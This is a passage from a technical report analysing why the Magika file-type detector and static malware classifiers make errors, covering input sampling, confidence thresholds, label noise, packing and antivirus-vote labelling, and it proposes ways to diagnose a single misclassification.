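Robust networks don't reliably share people's judgements either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik (2026) tested 17 robust networks on images built to make pairs of other models disagree. The networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time on the same images. Disagreement among people can't account for the 14-point gap. But the comparison doesn't show how often the networks were wrong about a true label established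 by other means.

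## File-type detection: why Magika can misread an obvious file

Comparing a classifier's answers with people's is fair only if both have the same information, and with computer files they usually don't. Someone who opens a script in an editor can see its name and scroll through all of it, while Magika, Google's file-type detector, ignores the name and uses at most about two kilobytes of the content. A file that is obvious to its owner can therefore be hard for Magika even when the complete file is unambiguous.

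A file is a sequence of bytes, and nothing in it reliably identifies the format. Every Windows program starts with the letters MZ, but a text file could too, and most source code has no such signature. An extension such as .py may be missing or wrong. The Unix `file` command identifies formats using handwritten rules. Google's *Magika AI powered fast and efficient file type identification* (2024) points out that such rules are especially hard to write for text formats and programming languages because their constructs are very similar.

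Magika uses a neural network to detect file types. Gmail and Google Drive use its output to decide which security scanner should check a file, so an error can send a file to the wrong scanner.

### From bytes to an answer

*Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first model's input is prepared. The program strips spaces and line breaks from both ends of the file, then takes 512 bytes from the beginning, 512 from the exact middle and 512 from the end. If the file is too short, the program fills the empty places with 256, a value no real byte can have.

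The network groups these 1,536 numbers into 384 chunks of four bytes and calculates 256 values for each chunk. For each of the 256, it keeps only the highest value from any chunk. A final layer turns the results into probabilities for 113 file types. The network is therefore sensitive to whether a telltale pattern occurs anywhere in the sampled bytes, but much less sensitive to how often or in what order such patterns occur, so a single passage typical of one file type can have a large effect.

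Each file type has its own probability threshold, and Magika returns the most probable type that passes. Fratantonio and colleagues set each threshold so that 99% of the answers naming that type were correct on a separate set of files. A probability of 0.80 was enough for HTML, the format of web pages, but gave poor results for PDF. If no type passes, Magika returns a generic "text" or "unknown", depending on what kind of type was most probable. Suppose the model gives JavaScript 0.55, Python 0.30 and shell 0.15, and none reaches its threshold. Magika then returns "text" rather than JavaScript.

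Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) presented a version that covers more than 200 file types. The model's input had also changed. In *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats*, a talk given a few weeks before the release, malware analyst Lagadec (2025) describes a 200-type model that takes only the first and last 1,024 bytes of a file. The code of Google's *magika 1.1.0* also uses the beginning and end of a file but not the middle.

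For a file of 10,000 bytes with no outer whitespace, the 2024 model received bytes 1–512, 4,745–5,256 and 9,489–10,000. The newer design receives bytes 1–1,024 and 8,977–10,000, so the input now includes a telling line at byte 800 but no longer includes one at byte 5,000. Fratantonio and colleagues had considered longer or additional samples but rejected them because they would slow the program, especially on large files.

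### What the accuracy figures measure

Fratantonio and colleagues tested the first model on about 1.2 million files, with roughly 10,000 of each type. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of "Python" answers that are correct, for example) with recall (the share of Python files that get that answer):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average was 99%. Plain text scored only 84%, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks) 92% and HTML 94%.

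The fallback rule partly explains the plain-text score. Whenever the model is unsure about a script or a table, Magika answers "text", which counts as a false plain-text answer. If Magika recognised 99% of the real plain-text files, an F1 of 84% would require a precision of about 73%, or roughly 3,700 false answers. The other 42 text types had about 420,000 test files in total, so it would be enough for fewer than 1% of them to fall back to "text".

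Plain text is also hard to define. Fratantonio and colleagues consider the label correct only if no more specific text type applies, but a shopping list with a hyphen before each item is both ordinary text and valid Markdown. HTML pages often contain long passages of JavaScript, which may explain some of the errors on them.

The high average doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is reliable in daily use, because the test contained equal numbers of every file type. PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, has an F1 of 99%. Suppose Magika finds 99% of PowerShell files and wrongly gives that label to one in 10,000 other files. In the test, it would label 9,900 PowerShell files correctly and about 110 other files wrongly, a precision of nearly 99%. But if only one in 10,000 files in a mail system is PowerShell, a million files would produce 99 correct PowerShell labels and about 100 wrong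 ones, a precision of about 50%.

This may be why Lagadec finds that Magika mislabels many files as PowerShell in practice, despite the excellent test score. Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't apply directly to other mixes of files, and suggest weighting each file type's result by how common that type is.

### When the telling text is outside the sample

A 20,000-byte Python program might start with a long copyright notice and end with a list of city names. A programmer would identify the language from the function definitions in between. Magika's current model would receive only the notice and the end of the list, about 10% of the file. Lines starting with # are comments in Python, Ruby and shell scripts, and a list of quoted names looks much the same in Python, Ruby and JavaScript.

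Magika might misread an unambiguous program because the 2,048 bytes it samples could fit more than one file type. A larger sample, or one taken from different places in the file, might fix this error, but more training files wouldn't.

A file's name can also settle its type when its content fits several. Lagadec shows a short file that is valid as a Windows batch script, a web page and a PDF document. On a Linux system, it opened in a text editor, a browser or a PDF viewer, depending only on its extension. Such a file is called a polyglot. It makes little sense to ask for its one true type without considering its name or the program that will open it.

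Lagadec argues that a detector should therefore start with the extension. His experimental tool, ftguess, lists the formats an extension allows and checks whether the content matches any of them. If the content doesn't match but the extension belongs to a script format, the tool accepts the extension with medium confidence. As a last resort, it guesses from content alone.

Fratantonio and colleagues chose the opposite rule, that detection must depend only on content, because extensions get lost in copying and people can fake them. The extension is good evidence of which program will open a file on someone's computer, but if it is missing or false, only the content can show what kind of data the file holds.

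Yet extensions also determined Magika's training labels, so the model had to learn to predict from a file's content alone a label that came from its name. If two people save identical text under different extensions, the training data contain the same input with two labels, and no classifier that uses only the content can get both right.

### Very short files and one line in four languages

The first model's accuracy stayed above 99% for most file sizes but dropped slightly for files under about 100 bytes. Fratantonio and colleagues inspected the failures on these small files and found that the model's confidence was low, so Magika typically returned a generic answer instead of naming the wrong language.

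Some tiny files really do fit several types. Fratantonio and colleagues use this 24-byte line as an example:

`_BUNDLE_START_TIME_="1";`

One 24-byte line of code stores the text "1" under a name and is valid in JavaScript, Python, Ruby and shell, so its content doesn't determine its file type. Magika labels it JavaScript, which Fratantonio and colleagues count as correct because they present the line as JavaScript code. If someone saved the same bytes as a shell script, Magika would have to give the same answer and would be wrong.

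The line could still be much more common in one language than in another. Tools that bundle JavaScript for phone apps write a variable with almost this name, so JavaScript is a sensible guess. If 70% of files containing only this line were JavaScript, the lowest possible error would be 30%, by the same reasoning as for the smudged digit. Using the file's extension as well could reduce that error to almost zero.

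A few more bytes can also resolve the ambiguity. Shell doesn't allow spaces around the equals sign in an assignment, so adding them leaves three possible languages. Another example in the paper has the spaces and a second line that defines a function containing `console.log("hi")`, which makes it recognisable as JavaScript. The file is still only about 60 bytes long, and Magika identifies it correctly, whereas `file` labels it ordinary text.

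Shortness and ambiguity are therefore separate problems. Google's *Magika*, the project's introduction for users, gives an even shorter example, a 37-byte JavaScript function that the program identifies correctly. According to Google's list of model changes, a later model became more reliable on short text after training on random snippets of longer files, so ambiguity can't have caused all the earlier failures.

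Unlike the 24-byte line, a long Python program may have imports and function definitions in its sampled bytes. If Magika labelled such a program as another language, neither ambiguity nor missing text would explain the error. The likely cause would be a misleading pattern the model learned or a defect in that particular model.

`file` has made a documented error of this kind, though the cause was a handwritten rule. Grubb (2022), in *Python file misdetection*, reported that changing `import os` to `#import os` in a Python script made `file` call it Objective-C. The `#` turns the line into a comment in Python, but Objective-C programs use `#import` to load other code. The rule that matched this text had a strength of 25, while the rule for a first line naming the Python interpreter had a strength of 15. Grubb could find the cause by comparing the two strengths. Magika has no list of rules,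 so finding the cause of a similar error requires experiments.

### Formats that resemble or contain one another

The first version of Magika avoided some hard distinctions by combining file types, such as putting JavaScript and TypeScript, which extends JavaScript, into one class. Magika 1.0 separates them, and Google says it can also tell C from C++, tab-separated from comma-separated tables, and JSON from JSONL, which stores one JSON record per line.

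Narrower classes are more useful to a code editor, but they can make a file ambiguous when a broader class would not. Almost any JavaScript program is also valid TypeScript, and a JSONL file with a single record is also valid JSON. If 4% of the files in two such classes contain nothing that distinguishes one class from the other, and each class accounts for half of those files, the lowest possible error for the pair is 2%. Merging the classes lowers that minimum to zero. But Google reports an average accuracy of about 99% for the newer models as well, so most files probably contain something that identifies the narrower type.

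Other files belong to two types because one format is a special case of another. Modern Word documents, Excel workbooks and Android apps are all ZIP archives with particular files inside, so calling a Word document a ZIP archive is true but not very helpful. Many older tools unpack the archive before deciding, while Magika works directly from the sampled bytes. It still scored 99% on both Word documents and ordinary ZIP files, so the sampled bytes are usually enough to tell them apart.

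Polyglots are harder because both types can be equally specific. Lagadec reports that Magika sometimes returns "installer" and sometimes "Java archive" for files that combine the two. The program returns only one type, so it always omits at least one valid type. Fratantonio and colleagues suggest that users could look at several of the most probable types, but they didn't test how well this works.

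### Wrong labels and missing types

Fratantonio and colleagues took the 26.5 million files in the first dataset from GitHub, a site for sharing source code, and VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. They assigned each file a type based on its extension, then ran some simple checks instead of inspecting every file by hand. Binary files had to contain the signature bytes of their supposed format, while text files only had to be at least 16 bytes long and contain valid text characters.

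These checks can't detect one programming language saved under another's extension. For example, Perl and Prolog programs both commonly use .pl, so a Prolog program could enter the dataset as Perl. A few stray files probably do little harm among thousands of Perl programs, but a consistent mix-up could teach the model a wrong association. The test labels came from the same source, so answers based on that association would be scored as correct. The model would also be scored as wrong for recognising a Python script saved with the wrong extension.

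Fratantonio and colleagues avoided checking labels with existing detectors. Trusting one detector would have copied its errors into the data, and keeping only files that all detectors agreed on would have removed the difficult ones. But without this check, some of the recorded errors and successes may be due to wrong labels.

For Magika 1.0, Google also used its language model Gemini to translate existing code and structured files from one format into another, which helped with formats that had few real examples. The intended type of each translated file is known in advance, but the file may not reflect the habits of people who normally write in that format, so good results on translated files wouldn't guarantee good results on real ones.

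Magika sometimes misreads a file because it doesn't support the correct type. In *A first look at Magika*, Jackson (2024) tried a few unsupported files in the online demonstration and got confident wrong answers. Magika labelled MOV videos as MP4, a closely related video format, and an MPEG video as an icon. Jackson stresses that his test was not systematic. He works in digital preservation, where archives may hold thousands of rare formats.

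Fratantonio and colleagues tried to prepare the model for unfamiliar files by training it to label random bytes "unknown". This changed accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points, but the test contained only the supported types and similar random data. Real videos are highly structured, unlike random bytes, so success on random bytes is weak evidence of how the model will handle a video format it wasn't trained on. Jackson similarly points out that the benchmark as a whole doesn't measure how often unsupported files get a wrong specific label.

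### Documented errors on files with enough information

Lagadec describes an error that seems to come from a misleading learned pattern. A colleague sent him a harmless message that their PowerShell scanner had blocked. The message was in Base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and Magika had labelled it PowerShell. According to Lagadec, many PowerShell scripts contain Base64, so the model had learned to treat it as a sign of PowerShell.

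The message's opening decodes to a French antivirus notice stored with two bytes per character. For ordinary letters, the second byte is zero, so the Base64 text contains many A's. PowerShell's option for encoded commands uses the same two-byte storage, so the model may have responded to this form of Base64 and not to Base64 in general. Encoding the same notice with one byte per letter and running Magika again would test this.

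In another of Lagadec's examples, Magika labelled a PDF from a malware collection as a certificate. The file had a few stray bytes before the PDF header, but the header was still well within the first 1,024 bytes, so the model's input included the text a specialist would use to identify the file. The stray bytes may have been added to confuse other software, so the file may not be a natural hard case.

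Issue 983 in Magika's tracker concerns a newer model that had become worse at recognising comma-separated tables (CSV). Google responded by training the next model on a new set of synthetic tables. CSV files have no signature, and a table with one column may contain no commas, so a few of them are probably ambiguous. But if an earlier model recognised a table from the same bytes, a lack of information can't explain the later model's failure on it.

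Deliberate changes can mislead the model much more reliably. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that changing 13 bytes was enough to mislead the original model in 90% of cases. A defended version that Gmail now uses was much harder to mislead.

### Diagnosing a single error

Google documents the information needed for several of the steps below, but the diagnostic sequence and most of the interpretation are this report's proposals.

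| Step | Documented | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find out whether the model or a fallback rule gave the answer | The program reports both answers and a score | – |
| 2. Inspect the bytes the model received | Extracting them is a separate step that developers can test | Using them to explain an error |
| 3. Show people only those bytes | – | The whole step |
| 4. Compare the top scores | Fratantonio and colleagues suggest this for files with several valid types | Using a narrow gap as a sign of possible ambiguity |
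| 5. Remove, replace or move passages | – | The whole step |
| 6. Try another model version | Google lists the changes between versions | Using a changed answer as evidence about the cause |

The first step is to check the detailed output, which, according to Google's *Magika Concepts*, lists the model's answer under "dl" and the program's final answer under "output". If a JavaScript file is labeled "javascript" under "dl" but generic text under "output", the model chose the right language but its score was too low. Switching from the high-confidence mode to the best-guess mode may then give the right answer, but it also leads to more wrong answers on other files. If "dl" is undefined, the program did not use the model, perhaps because the file was too small.

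The second step is to extract the sampled bytes with the same code that Magika uses. Copying the first and last kilobyte by hand may give a slightly different input, because the program strips whitespace and adds padding. Google's *Developer Notes* recommend testing the extraction separately, since a small bug there may affect the final answer only for very specific files. If a version of Magika for another programming language extracts the wrong bytes, the resulting error comes from its extraction code rather than from the file or the model.

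People who know the languages involved should then see only those bytes, without the file name or Magika's answer. They should be able to choose several types or say that they can't tell. If they can easily identify the whole file but not the excerpt, missing information is the best explanation for the error. If they agree on the excerpt and Magika is wrong, the excerpt probably isn't ambiguous. For the 24-byte line, a careful programmer should choose all four languages.

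The top scores give further evidence, but Magika's normal output includes only one score. To see the others, a developer would have to run the model directly. Scores of 0.46 for C and 0.44 for C++ would fit an ambiguous file, but they could also come from a model that had learned too little about how the two languages differ.

Editing the file can show which passage matters. To test for missing information, a developer could move a distinctive function from the middle of a long Python program to the beginning. If the answer becomes correct, the model probably needed text it hadn't received. To test for a misleading passage, replacing it with neutral text of the same length is better than deleting it. Deleting text brings new bytes into the sample, and in the 2024 model even a one-byte shift changes how the following bytes are grouped into chunks of four.

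If replacing a suspicious comment corrects the answer, the developer should also replace equally long passages elsewhere in the sample as a control. The comment is probably the cause only if those replacements leave the answer unchanged. Repeating the test on other files with the same comment would show whether the model has learned a general pattern or fails only on this file.

The last step is to check which model each version of Magika uses, then run another version on the unchanged file. For a time, Google's online demonstration ran an older model than the Python and Rust versions, so two people could get different answers from what seemed to be the same tool. The versions should also read the same parts of the file. If the 2024 model recognises a program that a newer one misses, this may be because only the older model was given the middle of the file.

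If another version classifies the same file correctly, that is evidence that the bytes contained enough information. One success could still be luck, so it helps to test a group of similar files. A newer version isn't always better. In *small csv files are classified as ascii text*, a report about the rule-based `file` tool, georges found that versions 5.44 and 5.45 recognised a small table as CSV, while 5.46 classified it as ordinary text.

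## Malware detectors and harmless files that resemble malware

Magika predicts a file's format, whereas a malware detector has to predict what a program would do when run. A static detector does this from the file's contents, without running the program. This is quick and safe, but most of what the detector measures is only indirect evidence of behaviour. A harmless program can therefore share most of its measurable features with malware, even if its purpose is obvious to anyone who knows where it came from.

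### What a detector measures without running the program

A Windows program has headers that describe its parts. Software can read these headers, along with the program's sections, resources and imported functions, without running the program (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026, *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*). Imported functions are routines from shared libraries, such as those for opening a file or drawing a window.

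Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, convert each Windows program into 2,568 numbers. These cover the header fields, the imported functions, how often each byte value occurs, and 76 text patterns that may hint at what the program does. Of the 2,568 numbers, 88 record errors and warnings that arise when software parses the file. Others describe the digital signature, which uses a certificate to identify the publisher. (Antivirus companies also use "signature" for a byte pattern taken from known malware, which is a different thing.)

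The numbers also include the file's entropy. For bytes, entropy is 0 if every byte is the same and 8 bits if all 256 values are equally common. Compressed and encrypted data come close to 8.

None of these measurements shows what the program is for. A backup tool and a piece of ransomware may both list a user's files, read them, encrypt them and write the results to disk. They differ in whether the owner asked for this and who holds the key, which a list of imported functions doesn't show. An analyst who read all the code might find out, so a program that is ambiguous given only the 2,568 numbers can be unambiguous given the whole file.

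Some features unrelated to a program's behaviour still predict its label. In a pilot test by Basciano and colleagues, the year a program was compiled separated malware from harmless files with an AUROC of 0.83. The name of the compiler and related tools gave 0.78 to 0.80. These features worked because the malware and the harmless files came from different sources, so Basciano and colleagues removed these features before testing their own detector.

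Their detector still reached an AUROC of 0.9946, so it didn't need those shortcuts. But at a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless files, it caught only 59.15% of the malware. Detectors have to work at thresholds like this because they scan so many harmless files, and even a 0.1% rate means 1,000 false alarms per million of them.

### Programs that do almost nothing

In *antivirus detects hello world executable as trojan*, a post to a programmers' mailing list, Ross (2010) describes compiling a "hello world" program, a beginner's exercise that prints a short greeting. When he tried to run it, Avira's antivirus software reported a trojan called TR/Rozena.feb. He sent the file to Avira, which confirmed that the detection was a mistake. Since Ross had also compiled the program himself, the true label, harmless, is about as certain as it can be.

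Detectors have also flagged programs that contain even less. PhotoDemon (2015), a photo-editing project, offers a 3 kB program that only opens an empty window, along with its source code, on a page it later updated. Avira and Baidu both flagged the program in 2018. In *Visual Studio 2008 build is a virus* (2021), a user of Microsoft's support forum reports that four products flagged a new project with one window and no lines of code.

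A likely reason detectors flag tiny harmless programs is that most of the code in them comes from the compiler. The compiler adds code for starting up, handling errors and shutting down, and it adds much the same code to malware. A larger commercial product has a publisher's certificate, version information, menus and help text, which make it look less suspicious. A "hello world" program usually has none of these.

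Suppose 90% of the training files that contain this startup code and little else are malicious, because researchers collect a lot of small malware and few people submit their programming exercises. A detector that uses only these features should then label all such files malicious, just as the best classifier always labels the smudged digit a 4. It will misclassify every "hello world" program, even though the full file shows clearly what the program does.

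The forum discussion gives this explanation some support, because the person who answered had seen similar alarms for small programs built with the 2008 version of the compiler and recommended a newer one. A better test would be to compile the same source code with several compilers and scan each result. The programs would all do the same thing, so if only one compiler's version caused alarms, the cause would have to be something that compiler added.

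Antivirus companies accept some of these errors in order to catch new malware. VirusTotal (2015), which scans files with many antivirus products at once, wrote that vendors face growing pressure to use generic signatures and rules of thumb, and that these often cause mistaken detections.

### The 58 macro files

Other false alarms involve large, complicated programs. Raff, Filar and Holt (2020), in *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives*, studied macros, which are programs inside Microsoft Office documents. They had 1,101,407 documents with macros. They also had 58 harmless files that a commercial detector had regularly flagged through several versions of its model. Most of these came from two widely used financial tools, and customers considered them essential.

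The commercial model combined many decision trees and used 328 features that analysts had chosen. On the main test set it caught 99.65% of malicious files and flagged only 0.093% of harmless ones, yet it got all 58 of the difficult files wrong. Changing the threshold didn't help because the models' scores for these files ranged from near 0% to near 100%, so a threshold that cleared them all would also have cleared almost every malicious file.

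The errors persisted after retraining, which is evidence against a model-specific defect and suggests that the files share features with malicious macros. According to Raff and colleagues, the files had large, complex code that did many of the same things as malware. Most of them were in an area where harmless and malicious files mixed on a two-dimensional map of one network's internal representations.

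This evidence is limited because successive commercial versions probably used similar features and training data, and could have repeated a fault in either. Models that read the macros' raw text got between 22 and 34 of the 58 files wrong, so the errors depended partly on how the model represented a file. But those models also caught far fewer malicious macros, so the comparison doesn't show that raw text made the difficult files clear.

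The method that Raff and colleagues used to correct the errors is more informative. They took a network that read raw text and adjusted only its last step, which gives each file a score w·x. Here x is the network's internal description of the file and w is a list of weights. A positive score means malicious. Whenever the model got a file wrong, they changed the weights to

w′ = w + [(1 − y w·x) / ‖x‖²] y x

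where y is −1 for a harmless file and +1 for a malicious one. This is the smallest change to the weights that gives the file a score of exactly y.

Suppose a harmless file x has a score of 0.8 and the correction lowers that score to −1, a drop of 1.8. The score of any other file x′ drops by 1.8 × (x·x′)/‖x‖². If that ratio is 0.9, the drop is 1.62, and if it is 0.05, the drop is 0.09. The correction also lowers the scores of files with similar descriptions and barely affects the rest.

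Raff and colleagues presented the 58 files in 200 different random orders and corrected the model after each error. The model made an average of 2.51 errors per pass through the files, and never more than five. Since a few corrections were enough for it to classify nearly all the files correctly, the files must have had a lot in common, as one would expect if most came from two products. They are therefore better evidence about a handful of difficult programs than about 58 separate ones.

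The corrections also made the model less likely to flag any file, and at the old threshold its detection rate fell from about 58% to 28%. Raff and colleagues then reset the threshold to allow false alarms on 0.1% of harmless files, as before. Detection returned to 58%, and all 58 files remained correctly classified. The network's description of the files therefore contained enough information to separate them from most of the malware it could detect. The overlap explains why the original models failed, but it doesn't make the files ambiguous.

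### Harmless programs that do suspicious things

Karbab (2026), in *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, looked at the false alarms of a detector that compares a program's functions with a library of known examples and asks a language model for five verdicts. It flagged 1.6% of harmless files. Karbab sorted these errors into three categories:

- Programs with encryption or compression routines, whose dense and complicated code resembled packed malware.
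- Network diagnostic tools that build their own low-level messages, which resembled malware contacting its operator.
- Programs that generate code while they run, as some text-search engines do for speed, which resembled malicious code that modifies itself.

Karbab doesn't report how many errors fell into each category, so the list shows which kinds of program led to errors but not which kinds were most common.

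These programs differ from "hello world" because they really do the thing that looks suspicious. The network tool sends unusual messages, as some malware does. An administrator who knows the tool's name and has read its manual would easily recognise it. Someone who saw only the function that builds the messages might reasonably be unsure, because that person, like the detector, lacks information about the code's purpose.

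Even full information about a file may not settle its label, because people disagree about what counts as malware. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, discuss grayware, software that people don't want but that isn't clearly malicious, such as some advertising programs. Six of the ten malware families that their static model missed most often were grayware. The other four were viruses that attach themselves to ordinary programs, so much of an infected file is harmless code.

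The two groups are hard for different reasons. An infected file is malicious by any usual definition, even if most of its bytes look normal. Classifying a program that fills the screen with advertisements may require a clearer rule about what "malicious" means, just as labeling the picture of dough required a rule about bagels.

Dambra and colleagues kept some borderline files out of their harmless set by discarding any with more than three antivirus detections, which they say removed files such as hacking and scanning tools. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes many of the harmless files most likely to cause false alarms.

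### Packing as a misleading cue

Packing compresses or encrypts a program and adds code that restores it at run time. This makes the file smaller or harder to copy and study. It also hides much of the original code from a static detector and raises the file's entropy, but the restored program normally behaves as before.

Malware authors often pack their programs, but so do ordinary companies. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, examined files that a security company had collected from its customers over three years. About 75% of the malicious files were packed, and in some periods so were half of the harmless ones. With those rates, packing is weak evidence. If 1% of all files are malicious, learning that a file is packed raises the probability of malware only to

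0.75 × 0.01 / (0.75 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.99)

or about 1.5%. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) similarly warns that detecting packing isn't enough to infer that a file is malicious.

Antivirus products have treated packing as strong evidence of malware. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a new installation of Windows 10, packed them with a commercial tool and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten products flagged each of 564 programs, or 92% of the total. The experiment is useful because the researchers knew the original programs were harmless and changed only the packaging.

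They also trained their own classifier on unpacked harmless programs and packed malware, and it flagged 23.40% of packed harmless programs as malware. When they added packed harmless programs to the training set, the rates of false positives and false negatives were both relatively low. The mistakes therefore came largely from the mix of training files, and many packed files must still have contained information useful for telling malware from harmless programs.

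That improvement didn't always carry over to new packing tools. When Aghakhani and colleagues left one tool at a time out of training and tested the classifier on programs packed with it, the false-alarm rate for three of the tools was between 43.65% and 83.06%. A packed file that is difficult for one model can be easy for a model trained on the same kind of packing.

Dambra and colleagues offer some evidence that their static model did not rely heavily on packing. Across 670 malware families, they found almost no correlation (0.015) between the share of packed files in a family and how well the model detected that family. A model that relied heavily on packing should have detected heavily packed families more easily. But packing also hides code, which could make detection harder, and the two effects may have cancelled out. The test also measured errors only on malware, so it doesn't show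 how often the model flagged harmless packed files.

### Which features a classifier uses instead

In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) used files collected by Aghakhani and colleagues and changed the mix of packed and unpacked files step by step to see what a classifier would rely on. Each training mix contained 4,396 malicious files, all packed, and about as many harmless ones.

For each mix, the researchers trained a neural network called TabNet five times, on five sets of files that overlapped as little as possible. They then used TRUSTEE, a tool that builds a small decision tree to imitate a model's answers. The tree's most important features serve as an estimate of the model's most important features. Finally, security experts looked up those features in the original files to see what they were.

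| Unpacked harmless files | Packed harmless files | Most important features |
|---|---|---|
| 4,396 | 0 | A byte pattern from the compiler; high entropy |
| 3,517 | 879 | Bytes from publishers' certificates |
| 2,637 | 1,758 | Certificate bytes; fragments of text |
| 1,758 | 2,637 | Certificate bytes; fragments of text |
| 879 | 3,517 | Certificate bytes; fragments of text |
| 0 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes; fragments of text |

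In the mix with no packed harmless files, the text "QQSV" was the most important feature in four of the five runs. These letters are four common machine instructions read as text. They come from compiled code, and packing usually hides them.

In the first run, QQSV occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless files and 339 of the 4,396 malicious ones. A rule that called every file with those letters harmless and every other file malicious would have been right about 80% of the time in this collection, although the letters give no information about whether a program does any harm.

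Once some of the harmless files were packed, bytes from publishers' certificates became the best predictor. In one run on the third mix, a six-byte sequence from the certificates occurred in 63% of harmless files and 4% of malicious ones. Certificate bytes remained important when every file was packed. Balancing the training set for packing therefore removed one cue unrelated to behaviour, but the classifier then relied on another.

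Mohammed and Zhang conclude that at least 85% of the important features were unrelated to malicious behaviour. Some of these features are more reasonable to use than others. A certificate, for example, can be reasonable evidence of who published a program, and a careful person might also trust a known publisher. But a harmless program from a hobbyist may have no certificate, so a detector that depends on certificates will tend to flag it.

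None of the six mixes contained unpacked malware, so in the first five a classifier could still learn that unpacked files were safe. Only in the last mix was packing useless as a cue. The study also didn't report how many packed harmless files each model flagged, so it doesn't show how much the different cues affected the number of false alarms.

The explanations also need some caution, because many features occur together and a small tree may pick one of them almost at random. When Mohammed and Zhang applied the method to an older version of the EMBER data, the tree relied on a single feature in two of three runs, a different one each time. Such a tree seems unlikely to closely imitate a classifier with over 95% accuracy.

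They also report that XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, relied on much the same features as TabNet. But for the mix with no packed harmless files, the five importance scores they give for XGBoost match TabNet's to three decimal places. Two such different models are unlikely to agree that closely, so this result shouldn't count as independent confirmation until someone checks it.

A direct test would be to remove the certificates from signed harmless programs and run the classifier again. If it began to flag many of them, it must have been relying on the certificates.

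### Labels made from antivirus votes

These experiments depend on knowing which files are malicious, and large datasets usually get these labels from antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues collected 3,238,315 files that first appeared on VirusTotal, which scans each file with about 70 products, between September 2023 and December 2024. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it when it was scanned again at least 30 days later. They labelled it malicious if at least five products with no known business or data-sharing links to each other flagged it. They discarded files that met neither condition.

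This rule removes many of the cases discussed above. The empty Visual Studio project had four detections and the empty PhotoDemon program had two, so neither would have entered the dataset with those results. A classifier can therefore score very well on EMBER2024 without being tested on many harmless files that a few antivirus products wrongly flag.

Harmless files that many products wrongly flag are a worse problem, because the rule labels them malicious and a classifier trained on those labels learns to repeat the products' mistakes. The packed Windows programs with more than ten detections would probably have met the threshold, unless most of the products that flagged them were related. In *CSAM* (2014), Ullrich describes a harmless file that 14 of about 50 products flagged.

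The threshold of five works well only if the products make different mistakes. Suppose 70 products each flag 1% of harmless files independently. About half of all harmless files would get at least one detection, but fewer than one in 1,000 would get five. The errors on the packed Windows programs were far from independent. The packaging misled many products at once, so extra detections added much less evidence than independent ones would have.

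Aghakhani and colleagues reduced this problem by combining three sources, including a company's record of what each program did when it ran. They discarded 4,113 of the 85,984 files because the sources disagreed about whether those files were malicious. The combined sources are better evidence than votes alone, but discarding the disagreements again removes files that may be difficult or ambiguous.

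### Malware that every product missed at first

Joyce and colleagues also built a "challenge" set of 6,315 files. No product on VirusTotal flagged them at first, but at least 30 days later enough products did for the files to be labeled malicious. Like ImageNet-A, the set was selected using earlier failures, in this case by antivirus products rather than the classifier under test.

That classifier, built from decision trees, was trained on 2,626,000 other files. Joyce and colleagues tested it on several groups of malicious files, each combined with the same 303,000 benign files. ROC AUC is another name for AUROC. Precision-recall AUC (PR AUC) summarises the share of flagged files that are malicious as the detector catches more of the malware.

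| Malicious files in the test | Share of malware | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 303,000 ordinary files | 50% | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| 2,709 files from families absent from training | 0.9% | – | 0.8992 |
| 6,315 challenge files | 2.0% | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |

The PR AUC scores of 0.9971 on the ordinary test and 0.5722 on the challenge test aren't directly comparable, because malware makes up a much larger share of the files in the ordinary test. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on the ordinary test and about 0.02 on the challenge test.

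With a threshold that flags 1% of benign files, the classifier caught 94.48% of ordinary malware. In that test, it would flag about 286,000 malicious files and 3,030 benign ones, a precision of 99%. If the test contained only 6,315 malicious files and the classifier caught the same proportion, it would flag about 5,970 of them and the same 3,030 benign files. Precision would fall to 66%, although the classifier would be no worse at recognising malware.

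The new malware families are a fairer comparison. They made up an even smaller share of their test than the challenge files did of theirs, which should have lowered their score further, yet their PR AUC was 0.8992. The small share of malware can't by itself explain the challenge files' score of 0.5722, so those files must have been considerably harder for this classifier.

ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of malware, supports the same conclusion. The chance that a benign file scored higher than a malicious one rose nearly 15-fold, from 0.31% to 4.58%. ROC AUC is the better of the two measures for comparing tests with such different mixes, though it doesn't show how many false alarms a user would face, and Joyce and colleagues consider it misleading here because of the imbalance.

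The challenge set also contains a larger share of PDFs and some other file types, but this doesn't explain the whole fall, because the same classifier's ROC AUC fell from 0.9981 to 0.9662 on 32-bit Windows programs alone.

Some of the difficulty may come from incorrect labels. A harmless file that no product flagged at first could later get five mistaken detections and enter the challenge set as malware. The classifier would be penalized for giving it a low score. Joyce and colleagues don't estimate how often this happened, and the votes alone aren't enough to determine it.

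The challenge files are called "evasive", but a lack of early detections doesn't prove that anyone designed a file to avoid detection. The malware might have been new or rare, or antivirus companies might not yet have written a signature for it. Some of the files may therefore be natural hard cases rather than adversarial inputs, and telling the two apart would require evidence of how and why each file was made.
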